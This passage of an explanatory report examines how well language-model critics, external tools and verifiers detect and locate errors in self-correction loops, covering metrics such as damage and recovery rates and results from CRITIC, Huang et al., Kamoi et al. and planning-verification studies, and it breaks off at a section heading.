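# How reliably language-model critics and external feedback locate errors

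## What a critic does in a correction loop, and how to count its mistakes

In a correction loop, an AI system checks its own output and revises it if it finds a fault. Most of these systems use a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to write text, code or plans. Language models make mistakes, often in fluent and confident prose, so developers add a critic, a component that examines the output before anyone relies on it. The critic is usually a second call to a language model, but it can also be a trained classifier or a test suite. Correction loops are common in code generation, mathematical problem-solving and agents, which are systems where a model works through a task over many steps by calling tools, editing files or browsing the web.

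A critic can accept faulty work, flag correct work as faulty, or detect that something is wrong but identify the wrong part. Whether the correction loop does more good than harm depends on how often each of these happens, how the repair step uses the critic's feedback, and how much of the work was correct to begin with.

Suppose someone asks an assistant to plan a day's journey to an island. The model produces a plan with a train that reaches the port at 14:10, a ferry that leaves at 14:00 and a hotel on the island. The critic detects that the plan cannot work and then has to locate the fault, which is the ferry leg. Next, the system chooses whether to edit that leg, start again with a new plan, ask the traveller about a later arrival, or stop and report failure. If it edits the leg to use the 16:00 ferry, the loop checks the plan again, because the later crossing might miss the hotel's last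 check-in.

Real systems often merge these steps. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages (first response, feedback and refinement) and notes that some systems skip feedback and ask the model for a better answer straight away. Those systems leave no diagnosis, so nobody can tell whether the model noticed the error or merely wrote something different. *CyberCorrect* (2026) describes the loop in terms of control engineering, with the generating model as the machine under control and error detection as its sensor. If the detector is wrong, the loop can make a wrong correction even when the generating model is good.

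### Where the feedback comes from

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) compares the parties in the loop to a patient, a doctor and a treatment: one model produces the output, a critic diagnoses it, and a refining model repairs it. The critic may be the same model that produced the output, rereading what it wrote. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no information beyond what it had the first time. The critic can also be a different model, a classifier trained on labelled examples to score whole outputs or single steps, or a tool outside any model. For the island trip, the tool would be the ferry company's timetable; for a program, it would be a compiler or a set of tests.

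The form of the feedback also affects whether it locates an error. Pan and colleagues distinguish a bare score from a comment in words. A score of 0.2, for example, doesn't show which part of an answer is wrong. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, similarly says that the signal from a verifier that triggers corrections determines when to correct, but only sometimes where.

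In experiments, researchers sometimes replace the critic with an oracle, a source of true answers or true error locations. Kamoi and colleagues class such set-ups as unrealistic, since a deployed system has no answer key. Oracles are still useful for studying the parts of a loop separately. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models were told only whether each of their answers was right. All five did better than when they reflected unaided, by between 1.1 and 7.4 percentage points, but they still had to work out the correct answers to the questions they had got wrong.

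### Noticing an error and pointing to it

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, splits self-correction into three tasks: detection, localisation and correction. Detection means deciding whether an output contains an error. Detection recall is the share of faulty outputs that the critic flags, and detection precision is the share of flagged outputs that are faulty.

Localisation means naming the step, line or component that contains the error. Let F be the set of places the critic flags and E the set of places that truly contain errors. Then

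localisation precision = |F ∩ E| / |F|

localisation recall = |F ∩ E| / |E|

where the bars count the members of a set and F ∩ E is the set of places that belong to both. If a biography contains three wrong dates and the critic underlines five passages, two of which hold wrong dates, its precision is 2/5 and its recall 2/3. What counts as a place is up to the researcher. *SHERLOC* (2026), a system that finds the code responsible for a bug, reports precision and recall both for whole files and for ranges of lines, and a critic could easily do well on the first and badly on the second.

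When an output has no errors, E is empty and recall is undefined. Anything the critic flags in that output still lowers precision, provided the researchers include clean outputs in the count. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*. Their benchmark, HaluCheck, plants false details in factual texts and in records of agents at work, and it counts every passage that a model flags in a clean text as a false positive.

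Benchmarks for step-by-step reasoning usually take a simpler form. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) numbers the steps of a mathematical solution from 0 and requires the critic to give only the index of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. F and E then hold at most one member each, so exact localisation is the share of faulty solutions in which the critic's index matches the label. The benchmark's F1 score combines this figure with accuracy on clean solutions.

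Detection is easier than localisation, partly because a guess is more likely to be right. A coin flip detects half of all errors, while a blind guess at one step in a ten-step solution is right a tenth of the time. In the single-answer form, naming the right step also flags the solution, so exact localisation can never exceed detection recall. Detection can also use more evidence, since an implausible final answer or a failed test is enough to show that something went wrong but doesn't identify the step.

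In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured detection and localisation on the same 237 worked solutions to hard physics questions. Eight models read the solutions without seeing the reference answer. On average, they flagged 62% of the 107 faulty solutions and named the correct first error in 26%. HaluCheck shows a similar gap for factual texts. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 85% accuracy at detection in English and an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 73% at localisation. GPT-5.4 scored 71% and 43%. These pairs exaggerate the gap somewhat, because guessing earns about 50% in detection accuracy and close to zero in localisation F1. The physics figures don't have this problem because both are shares of the same faulty solutions.

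Part of the difficulty is that people also disagree about where an error is. Before their main study, Yeadon and colleagues had six people annotate 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether a solution contained an error in 86% of cases, and on the exact step in 43%. Zheng and colleagues used up to five mathematicians per solution and still discarded about 30% of the solutions for lack of agreement. An exact-match score of 26% looks less poor next to human agreement of 43%, though the comparison is rough because the human figure comes from 18 solutions.

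A critic's mistakes can be hard to count when later steps inherit an earlier error. Zheng and colleagues point out that if a solution puts x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be correct and still rest on a false value. It is then unclear whether those later steps count as wrong. Their benchmark avoids the question by recording only the first error, but a critic that flags every affected step loses precision. The detector in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) also tries to mark steps that inherit an earlier error, and such marks made up 44% of all its false positives.

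The first error can also lie well before the first visible sign of it. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the step that introduces an error from the step that exposes it. In the island plan, the clash shows at the ferry, but the error may be in the first line, if it assumed a noon departure when the traveller had asked for an early start. The train follows sensibly from the noon start, so a critic reading from the top finds nothing wrong until the ferry. Blaming the ferry leads to a later crossing, when correcting the first line would have given the traveller the earlier train they wanted. Wang and colleagues prove that a verifier that judges each step only by what precedes it cannot always find the earliest point where an inconsistency shows, because two solutions can look identical to it and go wrong at different steps.

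Labelling rules also differ. Zheng and colleagues treat a missing justification as an error if the solution needs it. Yeadon and colleagues look for the earliest step that commits to a false claim, so they accept plausible but unproved statements, and they also excuse exploratory attempts that the solution later drops. The same solution could therefore have a different first error under each set of rules. Some failures have no obvious location. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), only 33% of a model's failed solutions contained a false equation that could be located, and in about half of those it was the first step.

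### A false alarm is not yet damage

The measures so far assess the critic's verdict, but users care about the output after repair. Measuring that requires counting correct and faulty outputs separately.

false repair trigger rate = correct outputs sent for repair / all correct outputs

damage rate = correct outputs that end up wrong / all correct outputs

A needless repair is different from damage, though people often confuse the two. It may only rephrase a correct answer, which costs time and money but leaves the answer correct. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, separate the two in a model with four probabilities: that the verifier accepts an invalid plan, that it rejects a valid one, that repair fixes an invalid plan, and that repair breaks a valid one. If there is a single round and every rejected plan is repaired, the damage rate is the probability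 of rejecting a valid plan multiplied by the probability that repair breaks a valid plan. Both can be large. In some of the repair runs that Wu and colleagues measured, the chance of breaking a valid plan was close to 94%.

High false trigger rates occur in practice, often alongside good recall, so recall alone can make a poor critic look good. *ORSMT* (2026) examines language models that turn optimisation problems into a mathematical model and a program meant to match it. The structural test in a checker called Opt-Verifier flagged 1,656 of the 1,905 cases where the program and mathematical model disagreed (87%), but also 4,576 of the 7,867 cases where they agreed (58%). The 58% is only a rough guide to the false trigger rate, because the program and mathematical model can agree while both misrepresent the original problem.

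Many teams cannot compute the false trigger rate, because it requires knowing which outputs were right before the critic intervened. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system with several critics, reports that errors got past all of them in 41 of 522 sessions. It gives no false trigger rate because the original code was not labelled. The paper argues that the loop corrects false triggers itself, since wrongly flagged work moves towards approval over further rounds. This is weak reassurance, because Wu and colleagues show that a verifier's approval rate can rise from round to round while the share of valid plans falls.

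The faulty outputs have a measure of their own:

recovery rate = would-be failures that succeed after the loop has run / all would-be failures

A correction loop can have a low recovery rate because the critic misses errors or because the repair step cannot fix them, and the two problems need different remedies. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), the loop fixed between 80% and 97% of the errors its verifier flagged, because the verifier also supplied the correct reference fact. But the verifier caught only 19% of the errors in claims about a material's formation energy, even after the researchers added a dedicated detector, so better repair would have changed very little for those claims.

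Agents require one more measure because an agent's "repair" can be any of several different actions. After a failed step, an agent might retry, roll back to a saved state, make a new plan, hand over to a person or halt.

correct recovery-action rate = failures that received a suitable action / failures on which the system acted

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, explain why the final result is a poor substitute for this figure. In their example, an agent editing a document saves two versions, one that passed its check and a later one that failed. After a crash, the agent restores the failed version and happens to repair it. The finished document is fine, but restoring that version was still a mistake, and the same agent might repeat it when it is less lucky. An agent can also be right to halt even though the task stays undone. The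 measure's weakness is that someone has to specify beforehand which actions suit which failures. Zhang and Liu wrote that policy themselves, so their tests show whether a system follows the policy but not whether the policy is wise.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are correct and 100 contain one error each. The critic flags 80 of the 100 faulty outputs and 90 of the 900 correct ones. It names one place in every output it flags, and it names the right place in 60 of the 80 faulty outputs.

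That makes 170 flags. Detection precision is 80/170, or 47%, and localisation precision is 60/170, or 35%. Localisation recall is 60/100, or 60%, and the false repair trigger rate is 90/900, or 10%.

Suppose the repair step fixes 70% of the errors that the critic located correctly and 10% of those that the critic flagged but located badly, and breaks 20% of the correct outputs sent to it. It then fixes 42 + 2 = 44 outputs and breaks 18. The recovery rate is 44%, the damage rate is 2%, and the net gain of 26 correct outputs raises accuracy from 90% to 92.6%.

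Some evidence supports the assumption that locating an error accurately helps a model correct it. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), agents told exactly which parameter of a tool call was wrong recovered in 37% of cases on familiar kinds of task, compared with about 24% after a generic warning. But locations from an unreliable source may do harm. When Li let three older models use their own guesses about where the error was, two corrected fewer mistakes than they had without any hint.

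The same invented critic would get quite different scores in different papers, depending on the denominator. Yeadon and colleagues divide by all faulty outputs, which gives 60%. For agents, Qiu and colleagues divide only by the faulty cases the critic detected, which gives 60/80, or 75%. Dividing by every flag, including false alarms, gives 35%. In HaluCheck, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 72% at detecting errors in English agent records and 76% at finding the step where they began. The second score seems to be higher only because it excludes the undetected cases.

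Papers use different names for the same quantities, so this report uses "damage rate" and "recovery rate" as common terms. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, uses "harm rate" where Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, uses "corruption rate". *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) pairs a "correction rate" with a "misjudgment rate", and *Reflection or Re-Generation?* reports a "retention rate", which is one minus the damage rate. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) uses "error detection" for precision and recall over individual errors, which measure localisation. Figures with a different base are easier to misread. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports wrong-to-correct and correct-to-wrong changes as shares of the whole test set. On that basis, the invented loop's recovery rate of 44% becomes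 4.4%, and its damage rate of 2% becomes 1.8%.

### When most outputs are already correct

Suppose the developers now switch to a better generator, so that 990 of the 1,000 outputs are correct, and keep the same critic and repair step. All the rates stay the same. The fractions in the second column are averages over many such batches.

| Invented figures | 900 correct at the start | 990 correct at the start |
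|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs flagged | 80 of 100 | 8 of 10 |
| Faulty outputs with the right place named | 60 | 6 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Detection precision | 47% | 7% |
| Localisation precision | 35% | 6% |
| Outputs fixed | 44 | 4.4 |
| Outputs broken | 18 | 19.8 |
| Net change | +26 | −15.4 |

A loop that gained 26 outputs now loses about 15, although neither the critic nor the repair step has got any worse. The loop can only fix outputs that are faulty, and that pool has shrunk from 100 to 10. It can only break outputs that are correct, and that pool has grown from 900 to 990. Zhang puts the relation into one line, where a is the accuracy before revision:

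change in accuracy = (1 − a) × recovery rate − a × damage rate

With a recovery rate of 44% and a damage rate of 2%, the net change in accuracy is 0.1 × 0.44 − 0.9 × 0.02 = +0.026 for the first batch and 0.01 × 0.44 − 0.99 × 0.02 = −0.0154 for the second. The change becomes negative when initial accuracy is above about 96%.

Two cases in Zhang's own measurements show the effect almost as clearly. Both involve intrinsic self-correction, with no separate critic. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, at first answered only 17% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly. Revision corrected 381 of its 1,089 wrong answers (a recovery rate of 35%) and made 44 of its 230 correct answers wrong (a damage rate of 19%), so accuracy rose by 25.5 points. The larger Llama-3.1-70B started at 89% on a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Its recovery rate was also 35%, and its damage rate was much lower,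 at 5.4%. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points, because revision corrected 122 of its 349 wrong answers but made 159 of its 2,921 correct answers wrong.

The second invented batch holds the rates fixed, but in real loops they may change. Reitich stresses that such rates are specific to a particular operation on a particular set of tasks. In one test, Llama 3.2 saw Mistral's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems and then solved the problems again. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers and spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones. Li suggests that a better generator may also leave errors that are harder to fix, after finding that the strongest of three models repaired 5 of its 30 errors unaided while a weaker one repaired 45 of 168. That difference could be chance, since the strongest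 model made only 30 errors. If Li is right, though, the true loss in the second batch would be larger than 15.

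## CRITIC and the self-correction surveys: what outside tools add to self-critique

A model that rereads its own answer has nothing new to check it against. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) gave models a search engine, a Python interpreter or a toxicity classifier to check their answers with, and compared the results with the same loop without the tool. The models (ChatGPT as gpt-3.5-turbo, text-davinci-003 and Meta's Llama 2) are several generations out of date, but the comparison is still useful because it shows how much a tool adds and how much more a perfect error detector would add.

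### How CRITIC works

CRITIC needs no extra training. A few worked examples in the prompt show the model what to do, and the loop then runs as follows:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It sends a query or a program to a tool and reads the result.
3. It writes a critique of its answer, using that result.
4. If it judges the answer correct, the loop stops. Otherwise it writes a new answer from the question, the old answer and the critique, and goes back to step 2.

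For factual questions, the tool is a Google search that returns up to 400 characters from the top page, and the model can revise its answer up to three times. For mathematical word problems, the model writes a short Python program, the interpreter returns either an error message or the program's numerical result, and the model can make up to four revisions. In both tasks, revision stops early if the answer stays the same for two revisions in a row.

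The third task is to continue a text without toxic content. The tool is Perspective, a Google service that scores text for insults, profanity and similar traits. The critique is a fixed sentence with the worst score filled in, and the loop stops when overall toxicity falls below 10%.

Of CRITIC's tools, only Perspective evaluates the output directly. The interpreter shows that a program runs and what it prints, but a program based on a misreading of the question can still run without errors. A search result may settle a factual question, but the model has to choose the right query and understand the result. In those two tasks, the critic is still a language model, though it has better evidence to work from.

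### With the tool, without it, and with an oracle

Gou and colleagues also ran an oracle version, which used the answer key to send only the wrong answers for correction. The table shows the percentage of math problems each version solved. GSM8k and SVAMP contain school word problems, and the problems in TabMWP come with tables of data.

| | First answer | Loop without tool | Loop with tool | Tool and oracle |
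|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, GSM8k | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 83.9 |
| ChatGPT, SVAMP | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 89.0 |
| ChatGPT, TabMWP | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 94.0 |
| text-davinci-003, GSM8k | 70.1 | 68.3 | 72.2 | 77.4 |
| text-davinci-003, SVAMP | 84.0 | 80.7 | 80.7 | 91.0 |
| text-davinci-003, TabMWP | 64.6 | 84.9 | 87.6 | 95.0 |

On GSM8k, ChatGPT gained 4.5 points without the interpreter and 5.7 with it, so the interpreter added 1.2 points. Using an oracle to identify the wrong answers added another 5.7. On SVAMP, text-davinci-003 lost 3.3 points with or without the interpreter, but gained 7 with the oracle.

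Search made more difference to factual questions. Averaged over three sets of questions, ChatGPT's F1 score (the overlap in words between its answer and the reference answer) rose by 7.7 points with search and by 2.3 without it. The score for text-davinci-003 rose by 5.6 points with search and didn't rise without it. This is to be expected, since a web page can contain a fact that the model doesn't know, whereas running a program only works out the result of what the model has already written.

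The toxicity results look the most impressive, but Perspective both supplied the feedback and did the final scoring. Without correction, 19% of prompts led ChatGPT to produce at least one toxic text in 25 attempts. The figure fell to 4% when ChatGPT corrected its text using Perspective's scores, and rose to 22% when it used its own scores. The experiment shows that correction with Perspective's feedback can lower a Perspective score, but human readers might judge the same texts differently.

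### What the oracle gap contains

The gap between the last two columns arises partly because attempted repairs damage some answers that were already correct. An oracle prevents this by sending only wrong answers for repair. It also forces another attempt at every wrong answer, including those the critic would have accepted.

An appendix to the CRITIC paper reports how ChatGPT's answers changed on GSM8k. The model first got 956 of 1,319 problems right. The loop then fixed 117 of the 363 wrong answers (a recovery rate of 32%) and broke 41 of the 956 right ones (a damage rate of 4.3%). Without those 41 losses, accuracy would have been 81.4%, so damage explains 3.1 points of the 5.7-point gap between the loop with and without the oracle. The other 2.6 points correspond to about 34 wrong answers that the loop fixed only with the oracle's help.

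There is no such breakdown for text-davinci-003 on SVAMP, where accuracy fell from 84.0% to 80.7%. The loop broke about 4% of the right answers if it fixed no wrong ones, and about 12% if it fixed as many as the oracle version did. A developer who saw only the fall in accuracy couldn't tell whether to work on detection or on repair.

A model's final accuracy can also rise when it detects few of its errors. In Li's later experiments, a Claude model recognised only 10% of its own errors but corrected 29% of them when it revised its answers. Many of those corrections must have come from the model answering again and happening to get it right.

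The same appendix suggests why the interpreter added so little. Only 21 of the 363 wrong programs failed to run. Another 61 printed an implausible result, such as a negative number where none made sense, and the loop fixed 57% of these. The remaining 281 ran normally and gave a plausible wrong answer, so the interpreter's output showed no sign of an error. The loop fixed 27% of these.

### Testing the critic on its own

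Gou and colleagues also directly tested how well the critic detects false answers. ChatGPT answered 500 questions from each of three factual question sets, searched for evidence, and rated each answer on a four-step scale from "absolutely correct" to "absolutely wrong". They compared this method with Self-Eval, in which the model judges its answer without searching, and with a rule that accepts every answer. The figures are the percentage of verdicts that were right.

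| | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 53.2 | 86.4 | 40.9 |
| Model's judgement without search | 62.5 | 83.8 | 54.0 |
| Critic with search | 73.0 | 88.2 | 76.5 |

On TriviaQA, where most answers were right, the model's unaided judgement was worse than accepting every answer, and the critic with search beat that baseline by less than two points. The critic with search did much better on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from more than one source and most first answers were wrong.

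A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The critic with search scored between 0.81 and 0.83. A method without search, which samples 20 answers and counts how many agree with the original, scored between 0.75 and 0.83 and tied with the critic on HotpotQA. So adding search did not always improve error detection, though search can also supply the missing fact. Neither measure gives the false repair trigger rate. The test also covered only whole answers, so it can't show whether the critic could point to the false claim.

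The answer key also had faults. When the researchers checked a sample of HotpotQA answers by hand, they found that 49% of the apparent errors remaining after CRITIC came from ambiguous, wrong or outdated labels. An oracle using these labels would send some good answers for repair.

### Hidden oracles and weak first answers

Several papers reported large gains from self-correction without tools. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced many of these gains to how the experiments were set up. Two methods, RCI and Reflexion, had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so right answers were not revised, as they could be in real use.

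Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without the oracle's help. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the oracle and fell to 74.7% after two rounds of revision without it. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the oracle and fell to 89.0% without it.

The contrast was greatest on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test on which GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the oracle and dropped to 38.1% after one round without it. The gain is weak evidence of better reasoning, because each question has five options and a model told that its answer is wrong can try another. Two random guesses among the remaining four options would have raised the score to about 88%.

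Huang and colleagues argue that the unaided models got worse because they could not judge whether their reasoning was right, and a request to look for problems pushed them towards changing their answers. On CommonsenseQA the wrong options are also fairly plausible, which makes switching easy. The wording of the request mattered too. Llama 2 started at 62% on GSM8K and ended between 30.5% and 41.5%, depending on which of three review prompts it was given. GPT-4-Turbo started at 91.5% and ended at 90% or 91%. With only 200 questions, that is a loss of one or three questions, which is better evidence that self-correction didn't help the stronger model than that it did harm.

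Some gains from self-correction came from a poor first prompt. In one writing task, the model had to use 20 to 30 given words, but the original prompt did not make clear that it had to use all of them. Self-Refine, in which the model critiques and rewrites its own text, raised coverage of the words from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues added the missing instruction to the first prompt, coverage was 82% before self-correction and 75% after it.

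On GSM8K, a debate between copies of ChatGPT reached 83.0% accuracy using nine model responses. Taking the most common of nine independent answers, with no critique, reached 88.2%.

### What counts as a fair test

In 2023, Pan and colleagues could write that numerous studies had found repeated self-feedback useful, especially where no outside feedback was available. A year later, Kamoi and colleagues went back over the experiments behind such statements and concluded that many papers had mixed up three research questions:

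- Can a model improve its best possible first answer using only its own abilities?
- Can it do so with the help of external information?
- Is the final output better than what other methods produce?

They call a test fair if the first answer was as good as the available resources allowed. If a system can search the web while correcting an answer, it should also be able to search while writing it. Otherwise the experiment may only show that search is useful. An unfair test can still answer the third question if the researchers compare the result with strong alternatives at a similar cost. Set-ups that use the answer key can't answer any of the three questions.

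Kamoi and colleagues count CRITIC's use of the interpreter as fair, since there is no easy way to run a program before writing it. Fairness is less clear on factual questions, because CRITIC's main results start from answers that ChatGPT wrote without search. On HotpotQA, CRITIC raised the F1 score of those answers from 42.8 to 52.9, a gain of 10.1 points. But ReAct, a method that searches while answering, reached 50.2, which is 2.7 points below CRITIC. When CRITIC started from ReAct's answers, it gained nothing on HotpotQA. On AmbigNQ, however, a set of ambiguous factual questions, ReAct scored 64.8 and CRITIC 74.9, so checking an answer after writing it added something that searching while writing had not.

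After applying these standards, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which prompting alone had produced successful self-correction on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. A model that lists politicians born in New York, for instance, can check the names one at a time. Otherwise, self-correction worked when reliable external feedback was available, or when developers had trained the model to do it, often on more than 100,000 examples.

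They conclude that generating feedback is the bottleneck, because models can usually refine an answer once they have reliable feedback on it. They recommend measuring the feedback directly, for example by its accuracy at detecting errors, as the BIG-Bench Mistake experiments do. CRITIC's oracle results only partly fit this conclusion. Even when an oracle identified which GSM8k answers were wrong, ChatGPT fixed only about 42% of them. But the model still had to work out what was wrong with each answer, so the remaining failures could come from poor localisation, poor repair or both.

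### Language models and programs as plan checkers

A program can check solutions to planning problems exactly. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, used this to replace one part of the self-critique loop at a time. GPT-4 proposed solutions, and either GPT-4 or a sound verifier, a program whose verdicts are always correct, checked them. The loop ran for up to 15 rounds.

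The tests used four kinds of problem. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. Graph colouring means colouring points so that no two connected points share a colour. In Blocksworld, the player must find a sequence of legal moves that stacks blocks in a given way, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the familiar words disguised. The first five columns of the table show the percentage of 100 problems solved. The last column shows GPT-4's false repair trigger rate in a separate test of it as a verifier.

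| | One answer | GPT-4 checks | Program says only "wrong" | Program names first error | 15 fresh answers, program checks | Correct solutions GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 20.7 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 95.8 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 15.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 97.1 |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions. Each rejection triggered another attempt, which was usually worse, and the loop often ran out of rounds. Blocksworld had the lowest rate of false rejection and was the only problem on which self-critique helped.

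The verifier's overall accuracy would have hidden the trouble. GPT-4's verdicts on Mystery Blocksworld were right 79.6% of the time, which sounds respectable. But 397 of the 500 plans were invalid, so a verifier that rejected every plan would have scored 79.4%. In graph colouring, rejecting everything would have beaten GPT-4 by four points. (For ordinary Blocksworld the paper prints an accuracy of 72%, but its own error counts imply 82%.)

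GPT-4's explanations were unreliable too. In graph colouring, its criticisms cited connections that did not exist. In one test on the Game of 24, it was given only correct expressions. It calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but accepted only 79.1%, so it rejected some that it had evaluated correctly.

These results also complicate the idea that self-correction suits tasks whose answers are easy to check. Kamoi and colleagues say it should work well on the Game of 24, because anyone can see whether an expression equals 24. A few lines of code can check that without error, but GPT-4 wrongly rejected a fifth of the correct expressions.

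Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback mattered little, and that the benefit came mostly from having many guesses and a sound verifier. That is true of three of the four problems, where blind resampling did about as well as feedback or could match it with a few more attempts, but not of Blocksworld. There, GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems when the verifier reported only that the plan was wrong, and 87% when it identified the first error. Blind resampling with 25 answers reached 72%. Identifying the first error probably helps because the moves before the first illegal one are still usable, so the model can keep them. In the Game of 24, feedback that an expression equals 12 gives little indication of how to reach 24.

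Gou and colleagues also compared critique with resampling, using the answer key for both. Critique with search scored higher by an average of 3.3 points for ChatGPT and 4.5 for text-davinci-003, but resampling scored 3.5 points higher for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Even the gains from critique with search are hard to attribute to the critique, because the resampled answers came from a model that could not search.

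GPT-4 did not tend to reject correct plans in every study. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), an earlier study of Blocksworld, the language-model verifier rejected only 1 of 55 valid plans but accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones. Part of this difference arises because the study judged the verifier on the final plan from each run, and a run ended as soon as the verifier accepted a plan. A verifier that accepts one in five invalid plans would eventually accept one in many runs, so 38 out of 45 overstates how often the verifier would accept an invalid plan the first time it checked one.

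### When the outside check is wrong

Some outside checks are less dependable than the programs that Stechly and colleagues used. Those programs worked because the problems were already in a formal language. Most plans are not, so a person or program has to translate them first. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-5 translated plans for a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can break a stated rule. If the translation is wrong, the model checker analyses the wrong plan, even if its reasoning is sound.

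Some translations gave no usable verdict. The researchers excluded these "unknown" cases from their scores and reported them separately, because counting them as valid can make accuracy and recall look better than they are. A working system still has to accept or reject an unknown plan, and it risks missing an error if it accepts the plan or making a needless repair if it rejects it.

Simple answer checkers also make mistakes. *TinyV* (2025) examined rule-based programs that compare a model's mathematical answer with a reference. These programs often rejected correct answers because of differences in language, format or notation, and the false-negative ratio was above 50% for one source of problems. Test suites for code also have limits. Both kinds of feedback are external, but their reliability still has to be measured.

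### Models trained to reason

Most of the experiments so far used models that developers had not specifically trained to check their work. Since late 2024, many developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. In a late addition to their survey, Kamoi and colleagues mention the first prominent example, OpenAI's o1, and note that its training taught it to recognise its own mistakes. Such models make the title of Huang and colleagues' paper out of date as a general statement, but they are consistent with the survey, which had already found that large-scale training could make self-correction work.

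*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* tested 11 correction methods on seven sets of questions, with models released up to early 2025. The reasoning models gained little from an extra round of correction and took longer. The paper suggests that they had already corrected most of what they could while answering.

As in the invented example, strong models may also have fewer errors left to fix. The same study measured recovery and damage rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult sets. With CoVe, in which the model checks its own answer piece by piece, it fixed 41% of wrong answers and broke 7.5% of right ones. With RARR, which looks for evidence on the web, it fixed 47% and broke 4.5%. At those rates, CoVe lowers accuracy once a model gets more than about 84% of its first answers right, and RARR once it gets more than about 91% right. Several of the models scored over 90% on GSM8K before any correction,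 so they had little to gain there even if their critics were no worse than Claude's.

The study also supports the value of tools, though not for every method. Averaged across models, Reflexion lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 18.8 points without tools and raised it by 3.4 with them. CRITIC lowered it by 9 points, the opposite of the original finding. These averages are somewhat uncertain because they come from only about 100 questions per set. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, the average first score was 18.6%, below what guessing would give. Some of the gains reported there, of up to 22 points, may therefore come from answers in a more readable format.

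Other recent work leaves the effect of reasoning training unsettled. Zhang included models trained to reason but says the study does not isolate the effect of that training. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) gave small models the correct answer and asked them to improve their earlier reasoning. Longer responses were associated with lower accuracy, both in ordinary models and in those trained to reason. Harder problems may lead to both longer responses and more errors, so this doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

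Reasoning models look much better at checking plans than GPT-4 did. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) tested how well several models found mistakes in plans for physical tasks. When DeepSeek-R1 flagged an error, it was right 98–100% of the time, but it found only 62–68% of the errors. OpenAI's o4-mini found 85–90% with a precision of 80–91%, and Gemini 2.5 found 84–89% with a precision above 96%. These figures aren't directly comparable to GPT-4's 97% false rejection rate on Mystery Blocksworld, because they measure precision and recall, and because Mystery Blocksworld hides the everyday meanings that could help a model spot a mistake. Still, a critic that flagged nearly every correct step could hardly have reached such precision unless most steps were wrong.

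The judge also has to be capable enough to assess the plans. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) used the smaller GPT-5-mini to assess plans from GPT-5.4 and repeated the evaluation three times to see how much the verdicts varied. The paper warns that a judge may not recognise a correct solution to a problem it can't solve itself. This is a particular risk for developers who use a cheap model to check an expensive one.

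*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that four models failed on most planning problems with solutions of 2 to 30 actions. The most common fault was choosing an action that was impossible in the current situation. Agents that could inspect the situation before acting often didn't, and the most expensive strategies cost 20 to 30 times as much without improving average success. The paper recommends a validator that blocks impossible actions before the agent takes them. Such a validator locates the fault as well as detecting it, because it blocks a particular action. It cannot catch an action that is allowed but leads away from the goal, and the action it blocks may be impossible only because of a mistake several steps earlier.

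## BIG-Bench Mistake: separating finding an error from fixing it

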